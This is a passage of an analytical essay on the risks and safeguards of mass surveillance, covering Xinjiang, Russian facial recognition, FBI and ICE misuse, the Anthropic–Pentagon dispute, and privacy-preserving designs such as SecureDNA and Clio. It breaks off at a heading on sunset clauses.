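European and US courts would differ over a Panopticon that had been built but not switched on. In *Klass v. Germany* (1978), the European Court of Human Rights held that a law allowing secret surveillance can interfere with people's rights merely by existing, because anyone it covers has to live with the possibility of being watched. The US Supreme Court took a narrower view in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), dismissing a challenge to Section 702 by lawyers, journalists and human rights groups because they could not show that the government had intercepted their communications or was certain to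 do so.

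## Estimating the risk of abuse and authoritarian use

Courts can examine the rules of a monitoring scheme, but officials may break those rules and a later government may rewrite them. Nobody can calculate how likely either is from first principles, so the best evidence is what governments and their employees have done with the systems they already had.

### How Xinjiang's police platform worked

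Xinjiang, in north-west China, is home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Riots in its capital killed nearly 200 people in 2009, and Uyghur attackers killed dozens more in several Chinese cities from 2013, so the government could cite a real threat. In late 2016 and early 2017 it introduced the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which gathers data about everyone in the region and flags people for the police to investigate.

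Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* is based on a copy of the officers' phone app that a German security company reverse-engineered. The platform behind the app collected data from street cameras, checkpoints, parcel deliveries, electricity use, petrol stations and devices that detect nearby phones. Officials added details such as height and blood type during home visits that families apparently could not refuse.

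The app listed 36 types of people for special attention and 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp. Other grounds for suspicion included using too much electricity, driving a car registered to somebody else and "often avoiding using the front door". An expert who authenticated leaked documents about the platform called it a machine-learning system that replaces human judgement. The app gives little sign of this, since it mostly reveals simple rules, such as investigating a driver who is not the car's registered owner. But Human Rights Watch never saw the central system, which may have been more sophisticated.

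When the platform flagged somebody, it sent a "mission" to an officer's phone. The officer questioned the person or their relatives, sometimes searched their phone, and reported whether the person seemed suspicious. Officials could then send the person to a "political education" camp without a trial or access to a lawyer.

In 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published secret bulletins about the platform. According to the Irish Times' *China Cables*, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang over about a week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps, detained 706 as criminal suspects, put 2,096 under surveillance and listed 5,508 as "temporarily unable to be detained". They locked up two-thirds of the people flagged, whereas the earlier illustration of a two-stage search assumed that human reviewers would clear 99% of the innocent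 people flagged by the software.

Another bulletin counted about 1.87 million Uyghur users of the file-sharing app Zapya, 32 of whom had reportedly joined terrorist organisations. That is about one in 58,000, so using the app was almost worthless as a sign of terrorism.

The Chinese embassy in London called the documents fabrications. It said that the camps provided vocational training and that Xinjiang had gone three years without a terrorist incident. Outsiders can't check the claim about terrorism because the government controls information about violence there. Even if it is true, a government that detains up to a million people will probably stop some attackers by chance.

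### Who ended up in the camps

A leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture gives the reason for each detention. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) reports that officials recorded terrorism or extremism as the reason for about 10%, and did not accuse even these people of committing or planning violence. About four in five of them were on the list because of something a relative had done. One woman had received four calls from a foreign number that turned out to be her sister's. Officials detained a man partly for studying the Quran in the mid-1980s.

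Another leaked list, from a different county, covers 311 people who had all been in the camps. According to *The Karakax List*, each had a relative who had gone abroad and not come back.

An official who worked with the platform described how its targets changed between 2016 and mid-2018. At first the police arrested people for spreading terrorist videos or funding a militant group. Then every area received a quota, and "we began to arrest people randomly", including drunks and people who argued with their neighbours. Later the official's colleagues were so tired that they asked leading questions, ticked the boxes and cleared nearly everyone. Officers that exhausted would have cleared a real plotter, so the platform was also failing at its official purpose.

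The authorities also began using the data to vet applicants for police jobs and poverty relief, and to choose Uyghurs for factory work elsewhere in China, often under coercion.

Xinjiang shows what can happen when a government defines terrorism loosely and no independent court reviews the results. It is not evidence that surveillance turns a free country into a dictatorship, because the Communist Party already controlled the police, the courts and the press. Most of the officials involved were carrying out government policy, so better supervision of individual officers would have changed little.

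### Facial recognition against Russian protesters

In 2019 Nikolai Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. The police found a video of this online, traced him through surveillance cameras and arrested him in the metro for holding an unauthorised one-man demonstration. In *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had violated his rights and that such use of facial recognition could deter others from protesting. Russia no longer complies with the court's rulings.

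*The stalker state* (2023), by the Russian human rights group OVD-Info, counts at least 595 cases in which the authorities used facial recognition against dissenters. The count covers only cases the group knows about. In 141 of them, police detained people who had not yet protested, often on public holidays when they might protest. Biometric Update's *Russia allegedly using facial recognition to preventatively detain protesters* describes interviews with 29 people whom police had stopped in the metro. Officers had indicated to all but one that biometric software had identified them.

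A journalist named Ivanov told the press freedom group IPI that the officers who stopped him did not know why the system had flagged him. His news outlet later found that the system's photo of him came from the outlet's own post about his release from an earlier detention.

Reuters' *Court cases that used Russian surveillance as evidence* reviewed more than 2,000 Moscow cases and found that cameras had played an important role in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. Courts upheld about 90% of the 153 convictions that defendants appealed.

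The software had recognised these people correctly, so greater accuracy would not have helped them. London's police use the same kind of technology, and the Russian system is repressive mainly because of who goes on the watchlist and whether a court will take them off. A watchlist can also change much faster than a camera network. Carlson, Laine and colleagues (2024) report that Russia tested its system on football fans at the 2018 World Cup and later used it to arrest people who had attended the funeral of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

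### Whether surveillance helps a government keep control

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether surveillance strengthens the government's hold on power in China. They used a database of 9,267 protests, political demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, compiled from news coverage. They also searched about three million government contracts to find purchases of facial recognition systems by local police and other security agencies.

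When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much the figures usually vary), agencies' purchases of these systems rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Police forces that bought the technology hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of those hired worked at desks.

It is harder to tell whether the systems reduced unrest. Places with more unrest buy more of them, so a simple comparison could make the technology appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but is outside officials' control. They checked whether weather that usually encourages unrest had less effect in places that already had more facial recognition.

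One standard deviation more facial recognition bought by the police reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter, though the true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to about half. The estimated reduction was half or more when the police had also bought many high-resolution cameras. Similar technology bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools made no clear difference, which suggests that police use was responsible.

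The contracts also helped improve the technology. Two years after winning their first security contract in an area with recent unrest, companies had produced about 49% more software than they otherwise would have and were three times as likely to start exporting. A government that buys tools to control its own population can therefore make better tools available to others.

Beraja and colleagues provide unusually good evidence that surveillance can help an authoritarian government stay in control. They do not claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI. Their data come from news reports, and fewer protests need not mean that a government is safe from a coup or an economic collapse.

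### Misuse by individual officers in democracies

In 2013 the NSA's inspector general told a senator of 12 confirmed cases in ten years in which employees had deliberately misused its surveillance systems. Several had spied on partners or former partners, and some cases came to light only because the employee confessed. In 2016 the Associated Press found that American police officers and other staff had resigned or been fired or suspended more than 325 times in three years over misuse of police databases. More recently, a police chief in Kansas used Flock's number-plate readers to follow his former girlfriend and her new partner, searching for their vehicles 228 times.

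These counts are minimums, since they leave out improper searches that nobody noticed. But the agency usually wants to stop the people who make these searches, because they break its rules for private reasons. It can record every search and check the records for signs of misuse.

### When the agency itself is the problem

Between 1956 and 1971 the FBI ran a secret programme called COINTELPRO to disrupt political groups. It first targeted the Communist Party, then expanded to the Ku Klux Klan, opponents of the Vietnam War and much of the civil rights movement. Headquarters approved more than 2,000 actions, including forging letters meant to break up marriages and friendships. In 1964 the bureau sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter with recordings from microphones hidden in his hotel rooms, and he took the letter as a suggestion that he should kill himself.

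Logging searches would not have stopped COINTELPRO, because the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, had approved the programme. It had run for 15 years when the public learned of it in 1971, after activists burgled an FBI office in Pennsylvania and sent the files to newspapers. A Senate committee later investigated.

The FBI's searches of messages collected under Section 702 are a milder example. A court opinion released in 2023 revealed about 278,000 searches that had broken the rules. Agents had looked for information on 133 people arrested during the protests over George Floyd's murder, and on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The problem was easier to fix because many of these agents seem to have misunderstood or ignored the standard for a search, rather than set out to persecute anyone.

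The FBI tightened its procedures under pressure from the court and Congress. According to official reports, its searches for Americans fell from nearly three million in 2021 to about 57,000 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, though a single hacking investigation accounted for about 1.9 million of the 2021 searches. Outside supervision can therefore work when supervisors see the records and can threaten to take away the power to search.

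AI may make surveillance harder to supervise. Patel (2026), in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, argues that using language models for such surveillance erodes the rules that protect Americans. One possible reason is that many of those rules apply when an analyst searches for a particular American. A model that summarises a whole collection of messages could reveal much the same information without such a search.

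### When an elected government chooses the targets

Much of the surveillance of migrants in the United States in 2025 and 2026 was government policy. The Intercept reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses Palantir software to track immigrants. Agents also have a phone app that compares a stranger's face with government photographs. Illinois and Chicago said in a lawsuit filed in January 2026 that agents had used the app more than 100,000 times.

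Some of the data came from agencies that had collected it for other purposes. In August 2025 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) gave ICE the addresses of about 47,000 people. For decades the government had encouraged immigrants without legal status to pay tax, and many had done so because the law keeps tax records confidential. A federal judge ruled in November that the IRS had probably broken that law by handing over the addresses.

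The government also tried to identify its critics. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the Department of Homeland Security had sent technology companies hundreds of demands for information about accounts that criticised ICE or reported where its agents were. No judge has to approve such demands in advance. The department argues that it has to protect its officers from threats and interference.

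Supporters can fairly say that the president had promised strict enforcement of immigration law and won an election. This makes the use of such tools more legitimate than a secret FBI programme, but it removes most of the usual checks. An inspector general who works for the government is unlikely to stop its main policy. The remaining checks are the courts, the legislature and the next election, or an earlier decision not to collect the data. Elections protect migrants the least because they can't vote.

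### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million to supply AI to the US military. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded that its AI suppliers allow "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

The Pentagon said that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and that it did not intend to conduct it. It also said that a contractor should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and an AI model can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

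The Pentagon has a serious point about democracy, because nobody elected Anthropic. But a promise to obey the law offers little protection if the law allows most of what people fear. A company's refusal cannot protect people for long either, since the government can use another supplier or an open-weight model. The refusal's main value may be that it made the public aware of a gap in the law that Congress could close.

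On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day and later added wording to it against the intentional surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic sued, and on 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, and scheduled a hearing for May. These rulings let Anthropic work with other agencies but kept it out of Pentagon contracts while the cases continued. Neither court decided whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance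 of Americans.

### The turnkey objection

Bostrom quotes the strongest version of the turnkey objection, from the writer Julian Sanchez. In 2013 Sanchez imagined compulsory cameras in every home that officials could activate only with a warrant, and supposed that officials used them "with scrupulous respect for the law over many years". He argued that the cameras would still be dangerous because they would be hard to remove and would give too much power to a later government that acted out of panic or malice.

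On this view, a good record offers limited reassurance. Suppose each election has a 1% chance of producing a government that would turn the system against the population. With an election every four years, the chance that at least one such government takes office within a century is about 22% (1 − 0.99^25).

In the 1930s, for example, Dutch officials built an unusually complete population register for ordinary administrative purposes. It recorded each person's religion, and after Germany invaded in 1940, the occupiers used it to find Jews. About three-quarters of Dutch Jews died in the Holocaust, compared with about a quarter of the Jews in France. Historians give several other reasons for the difference, including the form of the occupation and the lack of places to hide, so it is uncertain how much the register contributed. In 1943 members of the resistance set fire to the Amsterdam registry,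 but most of the cards survived.

Bostrom replies that a careful system built in calm times may prevent a worse one in a crisis. This assumes that a crisis would otherwise produce the worse system, and that frightened politicians would be satisfied with the one they already had.

American experience supports the first assumption. The NSA began collecting telephone records in bulk within months of the 11 September 2001 attacks, years before a court approved it. The second assumption is more doubtful. China had been building a national police data network since about 2000, yet it still expanded surveillance in Xinjiang after the 2009 riots. This example does not refute Bostrom, because that network was not the careful project he has in mind. But a crisis could also tempt politicians to remove the safeguards from a careful project.

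Bostrom adds that the protection might be worth having even if the system increased the overall risk of totalitarianism. Whether the protection would justify that risk depends partly on how long a tyranny might last.

### Whether a dictatorship could become permanent

Dictatorships have usually ended through a coup, protests too large to suppress, the death of a leader without a clear successor, or a foreign invasion. Total surveillance could expose conspirators and organisers before they had many supporters. AI monitors would also make a regime less dependent on human ones, who may stop obeying orders, as border officers did when they opened the Berlin Wall in 1989.

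Bostrom thinks general protection would need a worldwide system. Such a system could also remove foreign rivals. He warns that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress", because the regime might never let anyone try an alternative.

The economist Bryan Caplan estimated this danger in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). He guessed a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would arise in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate was 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and 25% if it fell to one.

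The evidence so far that surveillance can make a dictatorship permanent is weak. East Germany collapsed despite the Stasi, officials in Xinjiang filled in forms dishonestly, and facial recognition in China seems to have weakened one cause of unrest by only about a quarter. Members of a ruling group can also turn on each other. Some of these weaknesses would matter less with more capable AI, especially the reliance on tired or disloyal officials. Even so, predicting a permanent dictatorship means extrapolating very far from surveillance systems that are about ten years old.

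### An illustration of the trade

Suppose, using invented figures, that a country faces a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe and a monitoring scheme halves it to 0.05%. If the scheme also adds 0.05 percentage points to the yearly risk of lasting tyranny, and tyranny is exactly as bad as the catastrophe, the added risk cancels the benefit. Over a century, the risk of catastrophe would fall from about 9.5% to 4.9%, but the scheme would add a 4.9% risk of tyranny.

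More generally, the scheme's gain is cancelled if it raises the yearly risk of tyranny by *r* × *c* ÷ *w*, where *r* is the yearly risk of catastrophe, *c* is the share of that risk the scheme removes, and *w* is how bad tyranny is compared with the catastrophe.

| Yearly risk of catastrophe (*r*) | Share removed (*c*) | Relative badness of tyranny (*w*) | Added risk that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
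| 0.1% | 50% | 1 | 0.05 points |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1 | 0.01 points |
| 0.01% | 50% | 1 | 0.005 points |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.1 points |
| 0.1% | 50% | 2 | 0.025 points |

All these inputs are guesses, and so is how much a real scheme would increase the risk of tyranny. Tests with imitation plots could improve the estimate of *c* a little. The value of *w* is partly a moral judgement, and it depends on whether people could eventually overthrow the regime. People have recovered from many tyrannies, which would be impossible after extinction.

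Caplan's guesses show how much the answer can vary. Spread evenly over a thousand years, his 5% is about 0.005% a year and his 25% is about 0.029%. If a scheme required a world government and so raised the risk from the first figure to the second, the added 0.024 percentage points a year would cancel about half the gain in the first row. In the third row, where the risk of catastrophe is ten times smaller, the added risk would be almost five times the gain.

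Bostrom's reply can also change the result. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance of a shock leading to a rushed surveillance programme, and that one such programme in ten ends in lasting tyranny, for a yearly risk of 0.1%. If a careful scheme prevented half of these programmes, it would remove 0.05 percentage points of risk. This would cancel the risk it added in the first example, leaving the whole gain against catastrophe.

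The calculation also leaves out abuse that falls short of tyranny. COINTELPRO did damage without ending American democracy, and similar damage from a monitoring scheme would count against the scheme even if no dictator ever took control of it.

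## Choosing safeguards and checking that they work

A monitoring scheme can do more harm than good if it makes lasting tyranny even slightly more likely, so judging a scheme means judging its safeguards too. Some safeguards limit what a scheme collects, and others limit what officials can do with the data.

### Safeguards at each stage

This table follows data from the moment of collection to the day the power to collect it ends.

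| Safeguard | Harm it reduces | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Collect less | Nearly all of them, since nobody can misuse a record that doesn't exist | The agency buys the missing data from a broker |
| Process data on the device | Loss of control over personal information | A software update starts sending more data out |
| Reveal only matches | Strangers reading innocent people's messages | Most matches are false, or somebody secretly adds to the list |
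| Require several parties to unlock the data | Domination by one official or agency | All the parties answer to the same minister |
| Log every search | Misuse by individual staff | Nobody reads the log |
| Audit independently | Misuse that the agency overlooks or approves | The agency chooses what the auditor sees |
| Notify people afterwards | False accusations that nobody corrects | The agency postpones notice indefinitely |
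| Let the power expire | Emergency powers that outlast the emergency | The legislature keeps renewing them without evidence |

The safeguards near the top depend least on who is in office. If records are never collected, for example, a new government can't search them even if it dismisses the auditors. The drawback is that an investigator may later need those records.

Logs cost little to keep, and they work best when outsiders can read them. In 2025 journalists at 404 Media obtained a log of Flock searches from the police in Danville, Illinois, and found that officers around the country had run searches for immigration enforcement. An officer can make a log less useful by typing "investigation" as the reason for every search. An inspector could test for this by making an improper search and seeing whether anybody questions it.

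Requirements to notify people who have been monitored have a mixed record. Since 1968 American judges have had to ensure that people named in a wiretap order are told about it, normally within 90 days after the order ends, though a judge can postpone the notice. Under Section 702 the government has to tell people only if it intends to use the evidence against them in a legal proceeding. In 2012 the government's lawyer assured the Supreme Court that defendants would receive this notice, but the Justice Department had not notified any and started only in late 2013, after Snowden's disclosures.

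Mass monitoring makes notification even harder. If a system produced 300,000 false alarms a year, its operators would have to write to 300,000 innocent people to tell them they had been under suspicion. The letters would let people correct mistakes, but they would also remind people of the monitoring and might deepen the chilling effect.

### Structured transparency

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) offers a general way to think about the first four safeguards. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces standards, set in advance, about who should know what, when, and how they may use it. An old example is the secret ballot, which shows the public the total but not how anyone voted. Another is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can clear a bag without revealing its contents.

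They divide the problem into five parts:

- **Input privacy:** someone can process your information without seeing it, as a postal worker carries a sealed envelope.
- **Output privacy:** the person who receives the result can't work back from it to the information behind it.
- **Input verification:** the recipient can check that the information came from a trusted source, as a signature shows who approved a letter.
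- **Output verification:** an outsider can check that the processing was correct, as an auditor checks accounts.
- **Flow governance:** the people with a stake in the information can control changes to the arrangement, as when a deposit box needs several keys.

Information is hard to share safely for three reasons. Anyone who receives a copy can usually do what they like with it. Information also comes in bundles, so a customer who shows a driving licence to prove her age at a bar reveals her address as well. And an overseer who has to see the data to check it becomes another person who could misuse it. Trask and colleagues think that cryptography can greatly reduce the bundling and oversight problems, but that nobody can truly solve the copying problem.

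They also point out that the tools are morally neutral and that one must always ask "ideal for whom?" A secret police force could use perfect structured transparency to find dissidents while learning nothing about anyone else.

### Screening a DNA order without revealing it

Ordinary DNA screening can expose a customer's order, which may contain a trade secret, and the list of dangerous sequences, which an attacker could use to decide what to make. SecureDNA, a free system described by Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024) in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, aims to keep both private.

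A simple approach would be to scramble the order and the list with a hash, a one-way function that always turns the same input into the same code, and then compare the codes. But there are only about 10^18 possible pieces of DNA that are 30 nucleotides long (4^30), so a powerful computer could hash them one after another until it found a match. SecureDNA therefore adds a secret key, which separate servers hold:

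1. The customer sends an order to a DNA company. The company sees all of it, since it has to make the DNA.
2. The company's software cuts the order into short overlapping pieces and disguises each one with a random number.
3. The key servers apply the secret key to the disguised pieces and send them back.
4. The company's software removes the disguise. This leaves a code for each piece, which the software sends to a database.
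5. The database compares these codes with codes for dangerous sequences, which experts have made with the same key. It answers "accepted", "alert" or "denied", and signs a time-stamped record of how many pieces it checked and against which version of the list.

In simplified form, the software turns a piece into a number *x* and raises it to a random power *r*. The key servers raise the result to their secret power *k*, which gives *x*^(*rk*). The software then undoes *r*, leaving *x*^*k*. If the same piece is on the list, its entry is also *x*^*k*, so the two match, even though the company never learned *k* and the key servers never saw *x*. (The calculation uses a kind of arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly work out *k* from *x* and *x*^*k*.)

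| Party | What it learns | What stays hidden from it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Whether the order passed, and any match with a publicly known hazard | The rest of the list |
| DNA company | The order and the result | The rest of the list |
| Key servers | How many pieces they have processed | The order, the list and the result |
| Database | The order's length, and which coded entries it matched | The harmless parts of the order, and what the entries stand for |

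Anyone who stole the whole key could uncover both the orders and the list, so the system splits it into shares held by several servers. With five servers, for example, any three can do the calculation together, but two shares reveal nothing about the key. If an attacker has an independent 10% chance of controlling each server at a given moment, the chance of controlling at least three is less than 1%. The servers also replace their shares regularly, so an attacker can't collect them over several months.

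Baum and colleagues ran the system on 67 million base pairs of DNA that companies in the United States, Europe and China had made. It would have refused about 0.4% of the genes, all of them closely related to a listed hazard, so by their count there were no random false alarms. The buyers of those genes were still presumably legitimate researchers. For such buyers, the system lets authorised laboratories obtain the DNA with a certificate. The trial did not measure how often a determined plotter could evade the system.

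SecureDNA's code is public, so outsiders can examine it. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025) found a weakness outside the central cryptography. The servers did not verify who was contacting them, so an attacker who had corrupted one of them might have been able to bypass the query limits that protect the list of hazardous DNA sequences. The developers fixed the weakness in a later version.

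The method suits DNA because software can look for exact matches to known sequences and their predicted variants, whereas there is no comparable list of plots to match against. The design allows for a list that nobody can read in full, so nobody could check that it contained only pathogens. This secrecy is less dangerous in DNA screening than it would be in, for example, message scanning. If someone added a harmless gene to the list, a few scientists would have their orders refused and would complain, but if someone added a political slogan to a secret list for scanning messages, the police might visit everyone who had written it.

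### Exposure notification

In 2020 Apple and Google built a system to warn people who had been near someone with COVID-19. Unlike Singapore's TraceTogether, it gave the authorities no record of contacts to request. Each phone broadcast a random code by Bluetooth, changed it every 10 to 20 minutes and stored the codes it received from other phones. A user who tested positive could choose to upload the keys that had generated their own codes. Every other phone downloaded these keys, checked them against the codes it had stored and warned its owner if a match suggested a risky contact.

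Chris Wymant, Luca Ferretti and colleagues (2021) estimated how well this worked in England and Wales, where about 16.5 million people regularly used the app. Between late September and the end of December 2020, it sent about 1.7 million warnings without telling the government who had met whom. Using a model based on how many of the people warned later tested positive, they estimated that the app had averted 284,000 cases (plausible range 108,000 to 450,000). When they instead compared neighbouring areas with different numbers of users, the estimate was 594,000. The lower figure is safer, because areas with more users may also have been more cautious in ways the comparison missed.

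The design also limited what the government could add later. In April 2021 Apple and Google blocked an update that would have asked infected users to upload a list of the places they had visited, because the companies' rules banned collecting location data through the system. In this case the companies held the government to the original terms, but they were unelected and could have changed the rules themselves.

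Exposure notification worked because phone owners wanted the warnings. A plotter would switch such a system off to keep the phone from warning anyone.

### Scanning messages on the phone

Client-side scanning also runs on the device, but it reports on the owner. Software checks pictures or messages before they are encrypted and passes on any that match. In August 2021 Apple announced such a system for photographs being uploaded to iCloud. It would have compared them with known images of child abuse, using only images listed by at least two child protection organisations in different countries. Apple's reviewers would have seen nothing until an account had about 30 matches. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at one in a trillion per year.

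Within two weeks, researchers had extracted the matching software from iPhones and produced pairs of different images that it treated as the same. In October, Harold Abelson, Ross Anderson and other security researchers published *Bugs in Our Pockets*, which argued against the whole approach. They mainly objected that it amounts to bulk interception spread across everyone's devices. The phone's owner can't read the list, so a government could search for a banned leaflet just by getting it added. The people the software is meant to catch also have it on their own phones, so they can test altered images until one gets through, or send an innocent person images that trigger a false match.

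Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, replied in 2022 that they saw no reason why such scanning could not be safe in many situations. They thought engineers could manage the risks, for example by having several independent child protection groups agree on the list. This would make it harder to add a leaflet secretly, but it would not stop a parliament from openly ordering a second list.

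When Apple announced its plan, it promised to refuse any government's demand to search for other material. It suspended the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. By 2023 its head of child safety was arguing that scanning for one kind of content would open the way to bulk surveillance.

The European Union has had a similar dispute since 2022, when the European Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse that critics call Chat Control and that originally covered encrypted messages. *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) reports that the version member governments approved in November 2025 dropped the explicit duty to scan. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that negotiators have provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. Meanwhile,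 an interim regulation lets companies scan other messages voluntarily.

That exclusion is now in doubt. Ireland, which chairs the talks for the member governments, proposed removing the explicit protection for encryption from the voluntary rules, according to a document leaked on 1 December (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). The German Bar Association warned that this could permit scanning on people's devices. The European Parliament wants searches to target particular users and require a judge's approval (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). Breyer (2026), who campaigns against the law, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 security and privacy scientists have signed a letter against indiscriminate scanning. Negotiators plan to finish on 8 December 2026 but had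 not settled the main points a week earlier.

Supporters of broad scanning want to prevent serious harm to children. *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026) reports that at least nine governments want companies to be free to look for new abuse images and grooming, as well as known images. Spain's representative mentioned more than 1,000 abuse videos that a Spanish organisation had found on TikTok. That finding is a good argument for searching video platforms, but it is little help in deciding whether to scan encrypted messages on phones.

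### Summarising how people use AI

Anthropic's Clio, which Alex Tamkin, Miles McCain and colleagues described in 2024, is meant to show how people use the Claude chatbot without staff reading their conversations. One AI model summarises each conversation and leaves out personal details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. The system discards groups with too few users, and another model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. In a test on artificial conversations with known topics, Clio identified the topics with 94% accuracy.

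Clio has found coordinated misuse, including a network of accounts producing spam through conversations that looked harmless individually but formed a pattern together. Clio's privacy protection depends on models following instructions, which makes it weaker than SecureDNA's mathematical protection. Discarding small groups of conversations would also hide a lone plotter, so for safety work Anthropic lets a few authorised staff trace a suspicious group back to individual accounts.

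Output privacy protects individuals by preventing anyone from identifying them in a system's results. A search for a plotter has to identify someone, so no design for such a search can give everyone this protection. A well-designed system can protect the people it doesn't flag, but those it wrongly flags still need a fair investigation.

### "Provably beneficial surveillance"

Nielsen asks whether people could design provably beneficial surveillance, which would suppress catastrophic risks and guarantee liberties at least as good as today's. To be beneficial, it would have to preserve privacy, freedom of action and the ability to pursue most science and technology. By "provable" he means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere. He does not think anybody could prove a theorem about how a real government behaves.

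Nielsen is hopeful about safeguards because so few people have tried to build them into surveillance. Most surveillance systems have developed with little outside oversight or competition, and they seldom divide the work among people with different motives. He is also surprised that the big technology companies and the NSA have not hurt more people, since they hold far more information than the Stasi did.

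That comparison is less encouraging than he suggests. These organisations have mostly worked in countries with courts, elections and a free press, and those protections may explain their restraint better than the design of their systems does. Nielsen also says surveillance is naturally a monopoly, which makes competition hard to arrange. The messaging app Signal, his example of putting users first, protects people largely by collecting almost nothing, which a system for finding plotters can't do. SecureDNA comes closer to what he describes, though only for one kind of purchase.

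### Watching the watchers

David Brin proposed a different solution in *The Transparent Society* (1998). He thought that cameras were coming anyway and that the powerful would always find ways to watch, so people should insist on being able to watch them back. He imagined two cities with cameras on every street. In one, only the police can see the pictures, while in the other anybody can look through any camera, including those inside the police station.

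In 2003, Steve Mann, Jason Nolan and Barry Wellman used the word "sousveillance" for watching those in power from below. They tried it by wearing cameras into shops that filmed their customers, and staff often objected. Sousveillance has since had some important successes. When George Floyd died in Minneapolis in 2020, the police first reported a "medical incident". A teenager's phone video showed an officer kneeling on his neck, and a jury later convicted the officer of murder.

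Bruce Schneier answered Brin in a 2008 essay, *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*. He argued that a police officer who demands your identity card can use it to search police databases and detain you, while seeing the officer's card gives you no comparable power. Schneier concluded that giving both sides the same information doesn't make their power equal, and he favoured privacy for citizens and openness for governments. Brin replied that this imbalance was why citizens needed to see what the powerful were doing.

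Schneier's objection is the stronger one against a Panopticon. The video of Floyd's death mattered because a court was willing to convict a policeman. People can film an arrest in the street, but they can't film a search of a secret database. If everybody could see the raw feeds, stalkers could use them and plotters could see where the police were. Publishing the number of searches, their purposes and their error rates would give the public much of what it needs with less of this danger.

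### Secret courts and oversight boards

The secret American court that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance received nearly 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012 and rejected 11. That count understates the court's scrutiny, since its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, reported that about 24% of applications changed substantially during review in three months of 2013. But the judges normally heard only from the government, and they approved the bulk telephone records programme for seven years before one of them wrote a full opinion on whether it was legal.

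The court also depended on the agency to report its own mistakes. In early 2009 the court learned that the NSA had been checking incoming telephone records against a list of 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 of which met the required standard of suspicion. For several months afterward, Walton made the agency seek approval for individual searches. The court enforced its rules once it knew about the violation, but it took more than two years to find out.

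Similarly, Britain's surveillance commissioner found in 2019 that MI5, the domestic security service, had been handling intercepted data unlawfully. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that the failings went back to 2014 and that MI5 should have told ministers and judges about them years earlier. The judges had been approving warrants based on incorrect assurances.

The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) shows how quickly a government can weaken an oversight board. It needs three members for a quorum, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025), but President Trump removed members in January 2025 and left it with one. Two of those removed, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued, and Judge Walton ruled in their favour in May 2025. The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*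 quotes his warning that unlimited power to dismiss members would leave the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee".

The D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, suspended that ruling, so the two members stayed off the board. It later put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a similar case about the Federal Trade Commission (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025). According to Bureaucracy Times' *One Email Can Still Turn the National Labor Relations Board Off* (2026), the *Slaughter* decision has since ended protection against dismissal for members of independent agencies. The board members' case was still before the appeals court in November, when James's *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (2026) urged the judges to side with them.

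In 2014 this board produced the best public evidence on whether the telephone records programme worked. A scheme that relies on such a body should therefore specify what happens when the body can't act. For example, the power to search could lapse automatically whenever the board lacks a quorum, so a government that emptied the board would also lose the power.

### Sunset clauses

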